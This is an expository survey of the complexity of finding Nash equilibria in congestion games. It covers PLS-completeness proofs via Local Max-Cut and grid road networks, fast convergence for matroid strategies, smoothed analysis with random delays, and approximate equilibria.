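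If an unproved assumption holds, the starting state need not be contrived, but the games may still be. Tscheuschner reports that a standard local search for short tours needs fewer than a quadratic number of steps on random and real-world maps, although researchers have also constructed maps on which it can take exponentially many. Local Max-Cut has the same gap between practice and the worst case. Moving one vertex at a time works well in practice, and *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) states that worst-case analysis "cannot explain its good performance". This is consistent with the theorems, which require only that some games of each size are slow. The proofs use games whose delays a designer has chosen digit by digit.

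## How simple a game can be and still compute: from Max-Cut to road networks

In the games built so far, any set of resources could be a strategy, so the designer could choose the players' strategies as freely as the delays. In a road network, a strategy has to be a route, and wherever two routes cross, drivers get extra options the designer may not want. Equilibria could therefore be easier to find in road networks than in general congestion games.

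### The first proof for road networks

Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that they are not, at least when players have different starting points and destinations. They began with the translation described earlier, which gives each clause one resource for players on 1 and another for players on 0, and turned each resource into a road. Each player has two standard routes to her destination, one along the roads for 1 and one along the roads for 0.

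Since several players' routes use the same road, a player can follow her own route to that road and continue along someone else's. If this hybrid route still leads to her destination, she can take it, but it represents neither of the two values that her standard routes represent. An equilibrium with hybrid routes therefore might not correspond to any solution. Fabrikant and colleagues rule these routes out by choosing delays that make a player's two standard routes equally long and all her other routes longer. Some groups of clauses in Schäffer and Yannakakis's reduction were incompatible with this approach, so Fabrikant and colleagues had to replace them with three new kinds of clauses and rework the reduction.

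Ackermann and colleagues considered the resulting proof "not very instructive" and found a much shorter one. It reduces Local Max-Cut, which Schäffer and Yannakakis had also proved PLS-complete, to a very simple kind of game, and then reduces that game to one on road networks.

### From Local Max-Cut to a threshold game

The goal in Local Max-Cut, introduced earlier, is to split the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that moving any single vertex to the other group would not increase the cut weight. The cut weight is the total weight of the edges between the two groups.

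In such a graph, each clause of weight w from the 2004 proof becomes a triangle on its three variables, with edges of weight w/2. If all three variables have the same value, the clause fails and no edge crosses the split. Otherwise exactly two edges cross it, contributing w in total.

Ackermann and colleagues turn the graph into a threshold game, in which each player has only two strategies. She can stay out and use a private resource with a fixed delay, called her threshold, or join and use a set of shared resources. The game has one player for each vertex and one shared resource for each edge. A player who joins uses the resources of all the edges at her vertex. The resource for an edge of weight w has delay 0 with one user and w with two. If the edges at vertex v have total weight Wᵥ, v's player has threshold Wᵥ/2.

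The players who join form one side of the split, and those who stay out form the other. Let J be the total weight of the edges between v and the other nodes whose players join. The player at v has a cost of J if she joins and Wᵥ/2 if she stays out.

- If she has joined, J is the weight of her edges that do not cross the split. She has no reason to leave if J is at most Wᵥ/2, which means that at least half of her edge weight crosses.
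- If she has stayed out, J is the weight of her edges that do cross. She has no reason to join if J is at least Wᵥ/2, which again means that at least half of her edge weight crosses.

Moving a vertex raises the cut weight exactly when less than half the weight of its edges crosses the cut, so the equilibria are the locally maximal cuts. The game's improvement steps are also the moves that raise the cut weight. Rosenthal's potential for this game is the total weight of all edges minus half the cut weight, so a move that lowers a player's cost by 1 raises the cut weight by 2.

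In one example, players A, B and C form a triangle whose edges AB, AC and BC have weights 1, 2 and 3. The thresholds are 1.5 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C.

| Players who have joined | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Cut weight | Potential | Improvement steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 | anyone joins |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | B or C joins |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | A joins |
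| C | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | none |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 | none |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | A leaves |
| B and C | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | B or C leaves |
| everyone | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | anyone leaves |

The two equilibria are the same split with the sides exchanged. C is alone on one side, so the edges AC and BC cross the split, with a total weight of 5. When A and C have both joined, each has a delay of 2 on the resource they share. A leaves because her threshold is 1.5, while C stays because hers is 2.5.

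In this game, a vertex with three edges can act as a NAND gate. Suppose vertex g has edges of weight 1 to x, to y and to a vertex that always stays on side 0. If x and y are both on side 1, most of g's edge weight leads to side 1, so g's player prefers side 0. In the other three cases, at least two of the three neighbours are on side 0, so she prefers side 1. As before, the weights have to shrink from each gate to the next so that values travel in one direction.

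Local Max-Cut also describes systems that have nothing to do with traffic. If all players in a party affiliation game are enemies, each wants to be in the party with the smaller weight of enemies, and the equilibria are again the locally maximal cuts. A Hopfield network is a simple neural network whose units are on or off. A unit switches when its state does not match the sign of the weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus a threshold. John Hopfield found an energy function that acts as a potential, so the network settles if units switch one at a time. With thresholds of zero and only negative weights, the switching rule is that of Local Max-Cut, and Yannakakis notes that finding a stable state is PLS-complete even then. He also states in his survey that some networks need exponentially many switches from most starting states, whichever unstable unit switches next.

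### A grid of one-way roads

Ackermann and colleagues turn a threshold game with n players into a road network using a grid of junctions with n rows and n columns. All roads in the grid lead down or to the right. Player i starts at the left end of row i and must reach the bottom of column i. Each junction is itself a short road with an entrance and an exit, so it can have its own delay.

Let D be the sum of all the delay values in the threshold game. Each road to the right in row i has a delay of i·D, and the roads down have no delay. Player i needs i − 1 roads to the right to reach column i. She cannot drive up, so the fastest ones are in her own row, with a total delay of (i − 1)·i·D. Taking even one of them in a lower row instead would add at least D, which is more than the total delay she could face at the junctions on her way. Her best route therefore runs right along row i to column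 i and then straight down.

Two players on such routes meet exactly once. If i is less than j, player i drives down column i and crosses row j, along which player j is driving right. The junction where they meet acts as their shared resource. Its delay is 0 for one user and the weight of the edge between i and j for two, or 0 if the graph has no such edge.

A player who wants to stay out takes a direct road from her start to her destination, bypassing the junctions at both ends. The road's delay is (i − 1)·i·D plus her threshold. It is useless to other players, because those who start below row i cannot travel upward to reach it, and those who start above row i would come out to the right of their destinations and could not get back.

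For the triangle, D is 12, the sum of the three weights and the three thresholds. With A, B and C as players 1, 2 and 3, the network looks like this:

| Player | Start | Destination | Route through the grid | Delay without junctions | Delay of direct road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | row 1, column 1 | row 3, column 1 | down twice | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | row 2, column 1 | row 3, column 2 | right once, then down once | 24 | 26 |
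| C | row 3, column 1 | row 3, column 3 | right twice | 72 | 74.5 |

A meets B in row 2, column 1, and meets C in row 3, column 1. B and C meet in row 3, column 2. If B has also chosen the grid, C's delay there is 72 + 3 = 75, so she prefers the direct road at 74.5. In the threshold game, she makes the same choice between 3 and 2.5. The large row delays appear in both of a player's options, so they cancel out of the comparison.

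A player on any other route could reduce her delay by switching to her direct road, so no equilibrium contains such a route. Every equilibrium therefore gives a locally maximal cut. The reduction is also tight, so exponentially long improvement paths carry over to the network game. The proof uses Schäffer and Yannakakis's theorem without changing or simplifying their reduction, whereas Fabrikant and colleagues had to rework the theorem's proof.

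### Linear delays, two-way roads and other settings

Unlike most real roads, the grid's junctions delay two users but not one. Yannakakis reports that finding an equilibrium in a road network is PLS-complete even if all delays are linear, and a small change to the grid shows why. Let the junction for an edge of weight w have delay w for one user and 2w for two. A player who joins is then delayed by w at each of her junctions even if she meets nobody, which adds Wᵥ to her total delay. Adding Wᵥ to the delay of her direct road offsets this. The row roads and direct roads have only one user each when all players are on their proper routes, so their delays can also be proportional to the number of users. With a suitably larger D, every delay in the network is then a fixed number times the load, although these numbers still differ enormously. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion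 and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) adapt the grid to players who randomise.

Two-way roads cause a different problem, because players can drive up to a row with smaller delays. Ackermann and colleagues prevent this by giving every vertical road a delay of D², so the detour adds more delay than it saves. Each player also gets a new starting point outside the grid, with one road to her old start and one to her destination, both with delays of at least D³. These delays keep players from taking short cuts through one another's starting points. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete in undirected networks too.

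Threshold games can also be expressed as market sharing games, in which each player has a budget and chooses which markets to serve. Suppose a player has a budget of k, one market costs k, and k other markets cost 1 each. She can serve either the single market or all the others, which is the same kind of choice as staying out or joining. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete here too, if a market's payoff can depend in any way on the number of players who serve it.

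### Players with identical options

In all these games, different players have different strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues show that general congestion games remain PLS-complete even if they are symmetric, meaning that every player has the same list of strategies. They pool the strategies of all n players into one list and add to each strategy a marker resource for the player it came from. A marker has delay 0 for one user and a huge delay M for two or more. If two players share a marker, another marker must be free, and either player can reduce their delay by switching to a strategy with that marker, because M is much larger than the other delays involved. At equilibrium, each marker therefore has exactly one user, so each player fills the role of a different original player.

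When everyone in a road network travels between the same two points, however, an equilibrium can be found quickly. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel roads that take one player each, with costs d(1), d(2), …, d(n), where n is the number of players and d is the original road's delay function. Since delays never fall as traffic grows, a minimum-cost flow fills the parallel roads in order, and its total cost is Rosenthal's potential. A minimum-cost flow algorithm therefore finds the state with the lowest potential, which is an equilibrium.

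Markers do not work here because routes can be recombined. If access roads that are very slow for two users connect a common start to each player's own start, and each player's own destination to a common destination, a player can enter at one player's start and leave at another's destination. Ackermann and colleagues found that play in this network can still be slow. If each player begins on her own access roads, nobody gains by moving to an occupied one. The players then behave as they would in the original network, where every sequence of best responses may be exponentially long.

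### Players who interact with few others

In the threshold game, a vertex with d edges becomes a player who uses d shared resources when she joins. Ackermann and colleagues asked for the smallest maximum degree at which Local Max-Cut is PLS-complete. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* that the problem is PLS-complete for maximum degree five. Equilibria of congestion games are therefore hard to find even if no strategy contains more than five resources.

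The main obstacle to a low degree is that the search has to compare the values of two solutions. In the two-copy game, player F does this alone, so she interacts with every value bit. In Local Max-Cut, a single vertex can compare two numbers if it has two edges of equal weight for each bit position, one to the bit of the first number and one to the negated bit of the second. If the two bits agree, these neighbours are on opposite sides and their effects cancel. The weights at least halve from one position to the next, so the highest position where the numbers differ decides the vertex's side. For 100-bit numbers, the vertex needs 200 edges, plus one to break ties. Elsässer and Tscheuschner replace it with a group of vertices that have at most five edges each and together encode the side it would have taken.

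The problem is easy at degree three. Svatopluk Poljak proved that every improvement path in a graph with n vertices has at most on the order of n² steps, whatever the weights.

The case of degree four is unresolved. Burkhard Monien and Tscheuschner constructed graphs of degree four in which every improvement path from some starting split is exponentially long, and showed that finding a reachable local maximum is PSPACE-complete. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* gives a simpler family with long paths. Its graphs consist of levels of eight vertices, and each level makes the one below it go through all its moves three times. With ten levels on top of a single edge, the graph has 84 vertices and exactly one improvement path, which takes 354,290 moves. With 25 levels, it has 204 vertices and a path of about five trillion moves.

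None of this rules out a fast algorithm that finds some other local maximum. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) lists PLS-completeness at degree four as an open problem, and *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* still listed it as open in October 2026. For splits into k groups instead of two, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves hardness at degree k + 3, which is also five when k is 2.

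Play can be slow even when each player interacts with only two others, if players have more than two strategies. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* arranges 2n + 1 variables in a line, with five possible values for each variable and a table of weights for each pair of neighbours. From one starting assignment, there is exactly one improving path, and it has 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 steps, or about 8.6 billion for 61 variables. Making each variable a player and each table entry a resource turns this into a congestion game. Dynamic programming still finds an equilibrium of this game quickly. With two values per variable, no improving path has more than about n² steps. For three and four values, nobody knows whether every improving path from some start can be exponentially long.

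### Moving the large numbers from the roads to the players

The hard games above need edge weights or delays of very different sizes. *Node-Max-Cut and the Complexity of Equilibrium in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* (Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the large numbers belong to the players instead. In Node-Max-Cut, each vertex has a weight, and an edge's weight is the product of its endpoints' weights. A player's own weight multiplies all her edges equally, so the side she prefers depends only on the total weight of her neighbours on each side.

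Each vertex therefore influences all its neighbours with the same strength, which makes gates and circuits much harder to build. In earlier reductions, a control vertex could have heavy edges to the circuit it governed and light edges to everything else. Fotakis and colleagues design a "leverage" gadget that weakens the influence of a heavy vertex on a light one, and use it to prove that Node-Max-Cut is PLS-complete.

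They then build a road network in which a player of weight w counts as w users and the delay of every road equals its load. Each player has an upper and a lower route that are better than all her other routes. If two vertices share an edge, the upper routes of their players share a road, and so do their lower routes. On each shared road, a player's delay is her own weight, plus the other player's weight if both use the road. Her own weight adds the same amount to both routes, so she prefers the route where the neighbours she shares roads with have the smaller total weight. The equilibria are therefore the local maxima of Node-Max-Cut.

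With players of equal weight, an equilibrium would be easy to find in such a network. If a road's delay is the number of its users, no delay exceeds n, so the bound n·m·D given at the beginning limits every improvement path to n²·m steps.

Fotakis and colleagues also show that finding an equilibrium can be hard even in very simple networks if players have different weights. A series-parallel network is built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If all players have equal weight and travel between the same two points of such a network, a greedy algorithm finds an equilibrium. With weighted players and linear delays, the problem is PLS-complete. The proof reduces from Local Max-Cut and represents vertex i by three players of weight 16ⁱ. The network consists of two identical halves side by side. At equilibrium, each half contains at least one of the three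 players, and the half with two of them determines which side of the cut the vertex is on. The players' weights and the slopes of the delay functions grow exponentially with the number of vertices.

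## Conditions that force fast convergence: matroid strategies and random costs

In the slow games described so far, players can trade one resource for several others, so their choices depend on how sums of delays compare. The delays also differ enormously in size. Some kinds of strategies rule out such trades, and play then always converges quickly. Random noise in the delays blurs the differences in size, which is often enough to make play converge quickly too.

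### Strategies that form a matroid

Suppose each player has to connect a group of offices by renting links between them. She needs a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the offices and contains no cycle. With 51 offices, every spanning tree has 50 links. If she gives up one link, her tree splits into two parts, and every other spanning tree contains a link that rejoins them. She can therefore always replace a single link of one tree with a single link of another.

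The spanning trees of a graph form the bases of a matroid. A family of sets has this structure if, for any two sets B and C in the family and any resource x in B but not in C, replacing x in B with some resource y in C but not in B gives another set in the family. All bases have the same size, called the rank of the matroid. Another example is all sets of k resources from a list, which are the strategies of a player who must place k tasks on k different machines.

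Ackermann and colleagues proved that if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, best responses lead to an equilibrium in at most n²·m·rk steps, where rk is the largest rank of any player's matroid. The players can have different matroids and move in any order, and the delays can rise or fall with the load. Samuel Ieong and four co-authors had already proved a bound of n²·m for games in which every strategy is a single resource.

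If 100 players each build a tree of 50 links in a network with 1,000 links, the bound is 500 million steps, regardless of how many digits the delays have.

### Replacing delays with their positions in a list

The earlier bound n·m·D is large only because the largest delay D can be large. To remove D, Ackermann and colleagues sort all n·m delay values from smallest to largest and replace each one with its position in the list. Equal delays share a position, and no position is higher than n·m.

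This helps only if a step that lowers a player's cost also lowers the total of her positions, which it does not always do. Suppose a player may use any two of the resources a, b, c and d, where her delays would be 50, 51, 1 and 90. Other resources in the game have delays of 60 and 70, so the sorted list is 1, 50, 51, 60, 70, 90.

| Strategy | Cost | Total of positions |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 101 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
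| c and d | 91 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| a and c | 51 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Moving from a and b to c and d is an improvement step, but it raises the total of the positions. Her best response is instead a and c, which lowers both numbers.

In a matroid game, every best response that lowers a player's cost lowers both. Suppose she moves to a best response B*. By a theorem about matroids, one can pair each resource she gave up with one she took on so that undoing any one exchange would turn B* into another of her strategies. Undoing an exchange cannot lower her cost, because B* is a best response. So in each pair, the delay on the new resource is at most the delay she would have if she went back to the old one. In at least one pair it is strictly smaller, since her total cost fell.

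Each of these comparisons involves only two delays, and the smaller one has the lower position, so the total of her positions falls by at least 1.

Rosenthal's potential, computed with positions instead of delays, falls by the same amount. Each of the n players uses at most rk resources, so the potential is a sum of at most n·rk positions, each no higher than n·m. It therefore starts at n²·m·rk or less, which limits the number of best responses. If all resources have the same delay function, the list has only n different values and the bound drops to n²·rk.

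Best responses in a matroid game depend only on which of two delays is larger, so a designer cannot use one huge delay to outweigh several smaller ones. The gates built earlier rely on such a delay.

Players who converge quickly may still reach a bad equilibrium, and finding the equilibrium with the lowest total delay is NP-hard even for spanning trees. The proof encodes the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node of a graph once. For a graph with n nodes, the game has n players, and a link has no delay if exactly n − 1 players use it. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, each player can leave out a different link of the cycle and use the rest. Every link of the cycle then has n − 1 users, so no player has any delay. Conversely, the links used in any state without delay form a Hamiltonian cycle.

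### One resource for two

Ackermann and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a player's strategies are not the bases of a matroid and none of them contains another. Then she has two strategies X and Y, and a resource in X that no single resource in Y can replace. A designer can fix the delays on most of her resources so that she has to choose between one resource and two others.

For example, suppose a player has two routes, one using roads a and p and the other using roads b and c. She cannot replace a with b alone or with c alone, because neither swap would give her a complete route. If p never has a delay, she takes the first route when the delay on a is less than the sum of the delays on b and c.

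The argument about positions fails for such a choice. If the sorted list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, a player who exchanges a delay of 10 for delays of 4 and 5 saves 1, but the total of her positions rises from 5 to 7. Such exchanges are enough to build the binary counter described earlier, so no condition on the players' individual strategies weaker than the matroid property can guarantee fast convergence.

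The converse assumes that the designer can freely choose which resources different players share. In a road network, the map determines which routes overlap, so showing that the counter can be built there requires a separate proof. The counter also shows only that some sequences of best responses are long, and an equilibrium may still be easy to find.

The market sharing games from the previous section converge quickly if all markets cost the same, but may not if costs differ. With equal costs, a player whose budget covers k markets can serve any k of those that interest her. Her strategies are then the bases of a matroid, and play ends after at most n²·m·k best responses, where k is now the largest number of markets any player can afford. With different costs, a player may have to choose between one expensive market and several cheap ones, and the counter works again. This holds even if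 each market divides a fixed payoff equally among the players who serve it. A second player would then halve the first player's payoff, which is too large a change for the counter. Ackermann and colleagues therefore add n players to some of the markets, each interested only in that market, so that one more or one fewer user changes the payoff only slightly.

A game can also look like a matroid game without being one. In an overlay network, each virtual link follows a fixed path through an underlying physical network. If every player builds a spanning tree of virtual links, her trees are the bases of a matroid of virtual links. But the delays arise on the physical network, where replacing one virtual link means exchanging a whole path. Finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even if each player connects only three nodes. In the hard instances, one of her links has no delay, so she always uses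 it. She connects the remaining node by either a direct link or a virtual link that runs through the grid from the previous section. The direct link corresponds to staying out in a threshold game, and the link through the grid corresponds to joining.

### Symmetric networks are easy to solve but slow to play

Routes through a road network are not the bases of a matroid. As described earlier, even a network in which everyone travels between the same two points can have states from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long, although a minimum-cost flow algorithm finds an equilibrium for such a network in polynomial time.

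The flow algorithm avoids the long sequences because it can reroute several players at once, whether or not each of them gains. The road network with three players from the beginning shows how. A standard algorithm adds the travellers one at a time, each time in the way that raises the potential least:

1. The first traveller takes SXYT, which adds 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.
2. The second takes SXT. She is the second user of SX and the first of XT, which adds 3 + 2 = 5.
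3. For the third, SXT would add 8 and SYT would add 9. It is cheaper to send her to Y and let her take over the first traveller's place on YT, while the first traveller goes from X straight to T. This adds 4 on SY and 3 on XT and removes 1 on XY, a net increase of 6.

The total is 15, the lowest potential in the game, so the result is an equilibrium. But the last step raises the first traveller's cost from 5 to 6, so she would not have changed her route on her own.

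A planner who can assign routes can thus put all the drivers in equilibrium quickly, but not necessarily in one they would reach on their own. From the slow starting states, the drivers behave as they would in a network with different starts and destinations, so finding an equilibrium they can reach is still PSPACE-complete.

### Adding noise to the delays

The other way to make play fast is to limit the designer's control over the delays. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. Smoothed analysis takes an input chosen by an adversary, adds small random noise to each of its numbers, and averages the running time over the noise. If this average is polynomial for every input the adversary could choose, slow inputs must be rare even near the worst ones.

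*On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* was the first paper to apply this method to congestion games. Each value of each delay function is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The adversary chooses the distribution of each value, but its density can be at most φ, so an interval of length L has probability at most φ·L. With φ = 1, every delay is uniformly random. With φ = 1,000, the adversary can fix roughly the first three decimal digits of each delay, and the rest are random. As φ grows, the model approaches the worst case.

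Rosenthal's potential now lies between 0 and n·m. If every improvement step saved at least ε, no path could have more than n·m/ε steps, so a very long path must contain steps that save very little. Noise makes such steps unlikely. A player's saving is the sum of the delays she leaves minus the sum of the delays she takes on. If all but one of these delays are known, the saving lies between 0 and ε only if the last delay falls in a particular interval of length ε, which happens with probability at most φ·ε.

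A game has exponentially many possible steps, so summing this probability over all of them would give a useless bound. But many steps have the same saving, because the saving depends only on who moves, her old and new strategies, and the loads of the resources she leaves or joins. Suppose each player has at most k strategies and no switch changes more than B resources. Then there are at most n·k² combinations of a player and two of her strategies, and at most nᴮ combinations of loads for each, so the probability that some step saves less than ε is at most nᴮ⁺¹·k²·φ·ε.

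From this, the paper derives that the longest improvement path has an expected length of at most the order of nᴮ⁺³·k²·m²·φ, for every starting state and every order of moves. The average of n·m/ε over the noise could be infinite, because savings can, very rarely, be extremely small. However, a path cannot visit a state twice, so its length is at most exponential, and this cap makes the average length polynomial.

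The bound is polynomial if B is constant, but such games are still PLS-complete in the worst case. For example, in the threshold game built from Local Max-Cut with at most five edges per vertex, a player exchanges one private resource for at most five shared ones, so B is 6. This family of games therefore contains exponentially long paths without noise, but adding noise makes the paths at most polynomially long on average.

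The bound is very weak as a forecast of how long play takes. For such a threshold game with 100 players and 350 resources, it is about 7 × 10²³ times φ. The bounds are much better in a second version of the model, where delays are step functions and noise affects only the heights of the jumps, not the loads at which they occur. If each delay function has a single jump, the bound for the same game is about 3 × 10¹² times φ.

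Players in a road network may have exponentially many routes, which makes k too large. The paper avoids this problem by counting only the routes that can ever be best responses. If each player has polynomially many of these, and each consists of at most a constant number of roads, best-response play takes polynomial time on average. That constant appears in the exponent of the general bound, so the bound has no practical use when routes have fifty roads.

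Giannakopoulos (2024), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, removed the limit on B by having players ignore small savings. (An FPTAS is an approximation method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.) A player moves only if her cost falls by more than a factor of 1 + ε, and play ends in an approximate equilibrium. Each step therefore saves more than ε/(1 + ε) times the mover's cost, and this cost is at least the smallest delay in the game. Since the potential is at most n·m times the largest delay, the number of steps is less than

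(1 + 1/ε) · n · m · (largest delay / smallest delay).

Without noise, this ratio can be exponential. With noise, the probability that any of the n·m delays is below x is at most n·m·φ·x, so the smallest delay is rarely much less than 1/(n·m·φ). Using the same kind of cap on the length of a path, Giannakopoulos shows that the expected number of steps is at most

(1 + 1/ε) · φ · n² · m² · (m + 1) · ln(n·m) + 1.

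This bound does not depend on the number of strategies, so it holds for all road networks. It also holds for any starting state and any order of moves.

### What noise does to a circuit

A circuit made of gate players needs its delays in an exact order, each much larger than those after it. In the construction with α = 3, each gate's delay is nine times the next gate's, so scaling the largest delay to 1 gives 1, 1/9, 1/81 and so on.

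If φ is a million, every delay is spread over an interval at least a millionth wide. The seventh gate should have a delay of about 0.0000019, which is still larger than a millionth, but the eighth should have about 0.0000002, and the adversary cannot set a delay that precisely. From the eighth gate on, the best the adversary can do is make every delay a random number between zero and a millionth, so a gate may end up with a smaller delay than the gate it feeds. Its player may then keep a wrong value because of its effect at the later gate, as in the two-gate circuit with equal delays. Play still ends in an equilibrium, but the gate players' values may differ from the circuit's.

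Each additional gate multiplies the required φ by nine. A chain of 100 gates needs a φ of about 3 × 10⁹⁴, so a bound polynomial in φ allows extremely long paths.

### Rebuilding a precise scale from random weights

Local search can take exponentially many steps even with noise, because many random numbers together can replace one precisely chosen number. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* uses this for a local search that can move up to three vertices across the cut at once. The paper constructs n-vertex graphs that very probably have an improving sequence of length exponential in √n, even when all edge weights and the starting cut are uniformly random.

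The main vertices of the graph are v₁ to vₖ and w₁ to wₖ, no two of which share an edge. Each has a number of neighbours proportional to k. Moving a main vertex changes the cut weight by a signed sum of its edge weights. An edge counts as positive if the neighbour is on the same side and negative if it is on the other side. With enough random weights, some choice of signs brings this sum exponentially close to any target in a wide range. The search can set the signs by moving the neighbours first. Two extra vertices attached to each neighbour ensure that enough of these moves are improvements.

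After this preparation, moving v₁ or w₁ gains almost exactly 1, moving v₂ or w₂ gains 1/3, moving v₃ or w₃ gains 1/9, and so on. Moving a vertex back costs what it gained. The search can now count in binary, because the gain from one vertex pays for moving two vertices of the next level back. With two levels, and with gains multiplied by 3, the count goes like this:

| Move | Change in cut weight |
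|---|---|
| v₂ forward | +1 |
| w₂ forward | +1 |
| v₁ forward, v₂ and w₂ back | 3 − 1 − 1 = +1 |
| v₂ forward | +1 |

Each additional level at least doubles the number of moves. A single move can reset only two vertices, so the vertices w₂ to wₖ pass resets on to lower levels.

The counter depends on exchanging one vertex for two, as does the counter in games without the matroid property. If at most two vertices may move at once and the vertices that move have no edges between them, any improving sequence has at most on the order of n² moves. The proof places a token on each vertex that has not moved forward. When an improving move exchanges two vertices, the one with the larger gain moves forward and the other moves back, so the token passes to a vertex with a smaller gain. When vertices only move forward, their tokens disappear. There are at most n tokens, and each can be passed on fewer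 than n times because the gain falls with each pass. With one-for-one exchanges, only the order of the numbers matters, as in matroid games.

The long sequences are easy to avoid. In the third row of the table, moving v₁ alone would gain 3 instead of 1, so a search that always chooses the largest gain would not follow this sequence. The paper leaves open whether always choosing the largest gain makes the three-vertex search fast on all graphs with random weights.

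In a congestion game, only one player moves at a time, which corresponds to moving a single vertex. For this search, *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves an upper bound of φ · n^(O(√(log n))) on the number of moves, for every graph. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function. The argument about single steps is too weak here, because a vertex with many neighbours has exponentially many possible gains, and some of them are probably tiny. The paper instead shows that the moves in a long sequence are very unlikely to all have tiny gains.

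Researchers have proved that the single-vertex search takes polynomial time with noisy weights on complete graphs and on graphs in which no vertex has more than about log n edges. Schwartzman's *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* extends this to graphs whose edges can be divided into slightly fewer than log n forests, even if some vertices have very many edges. Whether the result holds for every graph is still open.

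### Games with few different delays

Noise gives every delay a different value, but play is also fast when a game has only a few different delay values, even if these differ enormously in size. The potential is a sum of at most n·m delays, so with k different values it depends only on how often each value occurs. It can therefore take at most (n·m + 1)ᵏ values, and an improvement path takes each of them at most once. With two different delays, 100 players and 350 resources, no path has more than about 1.2 billion steps. As long as k stays fixed, such games cannot implement a circuit that gives each gate its own delay, or any other construction with exponentially long paths.

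Ganian and colleagues use a similar count for local search on weighted graphs, and then prove a bound in which k no longer appears in the exponent of the input size. Their proof uses a method by András Frank and Éva Tardos that replaces k given numbers with whole numbers of at most

2 to the power 4k³, times N to the power k(k + 2).

The method guarantees that any sum of fewer than N of these numbers, each added or subtracted, keeps its sign.

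The same argument works for congestion games in which no switch changes more than B resources. With N = B + 1, every player prefers the same moves as before, so the transition graph is unchanged and the bound n·m·D applies with the smaller D. For fixed B and k, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n·m.

The new D is still huge, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ for B = 6 with two different delays and about 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ with three. With two delays, the simple count still gives the smaller limit on the number of steps unless n·m exceeds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶, so the improvement is purely theoretical for games of realistic size.

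## Approximate equilibria: does ignoring small gains help?

An improvement path can be very long only if most of its steps lower the potential by a tiny fraction of its starting value. Players who ignored small gains would never take such steps, so they might stop moving much sooner. Whether they do depends on whether they compare a gain with a fixed amount, their own cost, or the potential of the whole game.

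### What counts as a small gain

Suppose a player moves only if she would save more than a fixed amount ε. Each step then lowers Rosenthal's potential by more than ε, so the number of steps is less than

(highest potential − lowest potential) / ε.

If delays lie between 0 and D and players ignore gains smaller than ε, a game with n players and m resources ends within n·m·D/ε steps. When ε is one per cent of D, a game with 100 players and 350 resources ends within 3.5 million steps, however many digits the delays have.

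The drawback is that a player whose total cost is below ε never moves. In the two-gate circuit with delays of 81 and 9, a threshold of 10 would leave G₁ on the wrong value after G₂ had corrected its own, because G₁ can save only 9. A fixed threshold shortens play by ignoring what happens on resources with small delays.

A relative threshold treats players with high and low costs alike. A player makes only α-greedy steps, which lower her cost by at least a factor α. Play ends in an α-approximate equilibrium, where no player can lower her cost by more than that factor. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, compare the threshold to charging players a percentage of their current cost to switch. The earlier argument about the number of steps fails here, because a player with a very low cost can halve it and barely change the potential.

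One can also compare each saving with the potential, and stop when no single move would lower the potential by more than a small fraction ε. *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization* (Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, 2004) shows how to find such approximate local optima for every problem in PLS, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. For congestion games, a simple argument is enough. If every move lowers the potential by more than a fraction ε, about ln(n·m·D)/ε moves bring it from its highest possible value to below 1. This number grows with the number of digits of D, not with D itself.

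However, such a state need not be an approximate equilibrium. Suppose one driver has to use a road with a delay of 1,000, while another has a cost of 3 and could switch to an empty road with a delay of 1. Switching would lower the potential from 1,003 to 1,001, or by about 0.2%. If ε is 1%, the search may stop here, although she could cut her cost by two thirds. A smaller ε would fix this example, but when delays have a hundred digits, ε might have to be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the running time grows with 1/ε. Chien and Sinclair add that players who followed this method would need to know the potential of the whole game and limit their moves according to it, which selfish players have no reason to do.

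### Large gains are enough to compute with

In general, a relative threshold does not make equilibria easier to find. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* proves that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α above 1. This includes α = 1,000,000, where a player moves only if she can cut her cost by at least 99.9999%. Because the reduction is tight, it also shows that it is PSPACE-complete to find an α-approximate equilibrium reachable from a given state by α-greedy steps.

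Every exact equilibrium is also α-approximate, so approximate equilibria cannot be harder to find. They are not easier to find either, because in Skopalik and Vöcking's clock-and-controller game every improvement step is α-greedy, which makes every α-approximate equilibrium exact.

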